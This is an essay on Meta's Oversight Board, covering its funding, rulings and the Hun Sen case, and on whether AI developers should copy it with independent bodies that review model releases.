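Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled more cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. They also said Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board. In May, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money had secured the Board's operations through 2028. Reuters put the amount at $13 million, less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta had promised in 2024.

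Meta cannot punish the Board for a ruling by taking back money it has already paid, because those payments are irrevocable. But it can let the money run out, and no director can make Zuckerberg keep funding the Board, because he controls most of the stockholder votes.

### Appeals, rulings and recommendations

The Board hears a tiny share of the appeals it receives. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million and published 12 case decisions, roughly one for every 108,000 appeals. By July 2026 it had issued more than 200 decisions. It can now work faster partly because it uses a short procedure, called a summary decision, for cases in which Meta has already admitted its mistake.

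Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* states that the company implemented about 75 percent of the Board's recommendations. This overstates implementation, because a similar figure of 74 percent in the Board's annual report for 2024 also includes recommendations still in progress and ones that Meta described as work it already did.

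Some of the Board's recommendations changed what users see. In response to them, Meta began labelling content made or altered with AI. Individual rulings can also affect more than one post. Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan rose by 29 percent after the Board's decision about it, according to mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's own report. The protests themselves may explain some of that increase.

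### A prime minister's threat

A Cambodian case from 2023 shows how differently Meta can treat a ruling and a recommendation. In a speech on Facebook on January 9, Prime Minister Hun Sen told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the courts and a bat, and threatened to send gangsters to their homes. After users reported the video, Meta concluded that it broke the rule against inciting violence but left it online because the company considered it newsworthy.

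On June 29 the Board overturned that decision, finding that the danger to Hun Sen's opponents outweighed the public's interest in seeing the video. Meta removed the video. The Board also recommended suspending his Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months, but it could not force Meta to do so. Meta refused, which left Hun Sen able to keep posting from the same accounts.

By the time of the ruling, the video had been online for 171 days and had about 600,000 views, and a national election was less than four weeks away. Removing it then could not undo any intimidation it had already caused.

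### New rules in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. Ground News' *Meta Commits Additional Funding to Oversight Board Through 2028* notes that he blamed the old approach for excessive censorship. The bylaws require the Board to publish any opinion that Meta requests and receives, and the Board had published none on these changes. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its usual procedure.

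Meta did not have to defy any ruling to change its policies. The Board judges posts mainly against Meta's own policies and values, so it then had to apply the new policies. Anyone checking OpenAI's releases against its safety framework was in the same position after OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The Board has some protection because it also considers international human rights law, which Meta cannot rewrite. It can use that law to criticise a policy, but its advice to change the policy isn't binding.

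### The proposal to copy the Board

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose that AI developers set up similar bodies, which would decide specific cases and publish reasoned opinions on whether the company had kept to its stated values. At a minimum, they want:

- irrevocable funding
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
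- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos have a professional interest in the idea because both are members of the Oversight Board, which they call "far from perfect." Carozza has said that the Board will share its lessons with AI developers. Platformer reported that, if Meta stopped paying, one option was for the trust to create a new body to work for other technology platforms. Such a body would need clients, and AI developers could fill that role.

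The proposal could still be right, and parts of it would improve on what developers have now. For instance, Yoshino and Lemos criticise the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees. Their argument is weakest where they call the problem of constraining private power "fundamentally the same" in content moderation and AI. A model release differs from a post in at least four ways that affect the design.

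### What would work for a model release

The Board usually reviews a decision after Meta has carried it out. This is tolerable when Meta has wrongly removed a post, because Meta can restore it. A harmful AI release may be impossible to undo, so the developer would have to hold the model until a review body had ruled. That body also couldn't wait for appeals, since outsiders may not know that a release is coming. The developer would have to refer every model above an agreed level of danger.

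The evidence is also harder to get and understand. Five educated people can read a disputed post in a minute, but they would need technical staff to judge whether a model's safeguards can withstand an expert attacker. If an AI developer could refuse the panel's questions, as Meta can, it could withhold the one test result that mattered. The panel would need the right to see whatever the company's own safety staff can see, and embedded evaluators could help it find the important parts.

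The need for secrecy doesn't have to stop a body that reviews an AI developer's decisions from publishing its reasons. Meta gets about three days to check each Oversight Board ruling for users' private information before publication, but it cannot change the substance. An AI developer could have the same few days to remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and the review body would settle any disagreement.

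The third difference is that release decisions are rare and urgent. A standard case can take about six months from appeal to ruling, far longer than a leading AI model usually stays ahead. Even the 30-day procedure can be too slow for Meta's own emergencies. On Saturday, October 17, 2026, Meta's automated systems deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a movement that was holding protests against President Trump. Meta apologised on Monday, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs (2026) issued a critical statement on Tuesday, after the protests. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that on Monday, Brazil's electoral court also gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating two presidential candidates equally. During the week, the court doubled the daily fine Meta would face for failing to comply with an order, according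 to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

Thirty days could be enough to review a planned release if the review began before the launch, since American officials test new models in the same amount of time. But with only a handful of releases a year, members of a panel drawn at random from a large board would have little chance to gain experience. A small standing panel would do better, especially if it also ruled on whether to restart dangerous training runs.

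Finally, an AI developer would have far more to lose from a ruling than Meta does. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. If a developer earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to raise this by 10 percent, each week of delay costs it about $96 million, over three times what Meta had promised the Board for a whole year. A developer that lost one such ruling would have a strong reason to stop funding the body that made it. Irrevocable funding would help only if it lasted well beyond the dispute. The trust would need $750 million at the start to pay out $30 million a year permanently at a 4 percent return. A frontier developer could afford that, and the body's members would never have to ask it for more money.

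The protections for members should transfer almost unchanged. Fixed terms, removal only for cause and a board that picks its own candidates work the same way whatever the members are judging. A single non-renewable term would be safer still, because nobody would have to approve a member for a second one. The trustees would need the same protections, or the company could pressure the members through them.

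Yoshino and Lemos want a clear line between binding decisions and advice, but they don't specify which of a developer's decisions belong on each side. If a developer drew the line where Meta does, the outside body could block a single release but only give advice on the safety framework. The developer could then weaken the framework and submit the same model again. To prevent this, the developer should need the body's consent to weaken the framework, but not to make it stricter.
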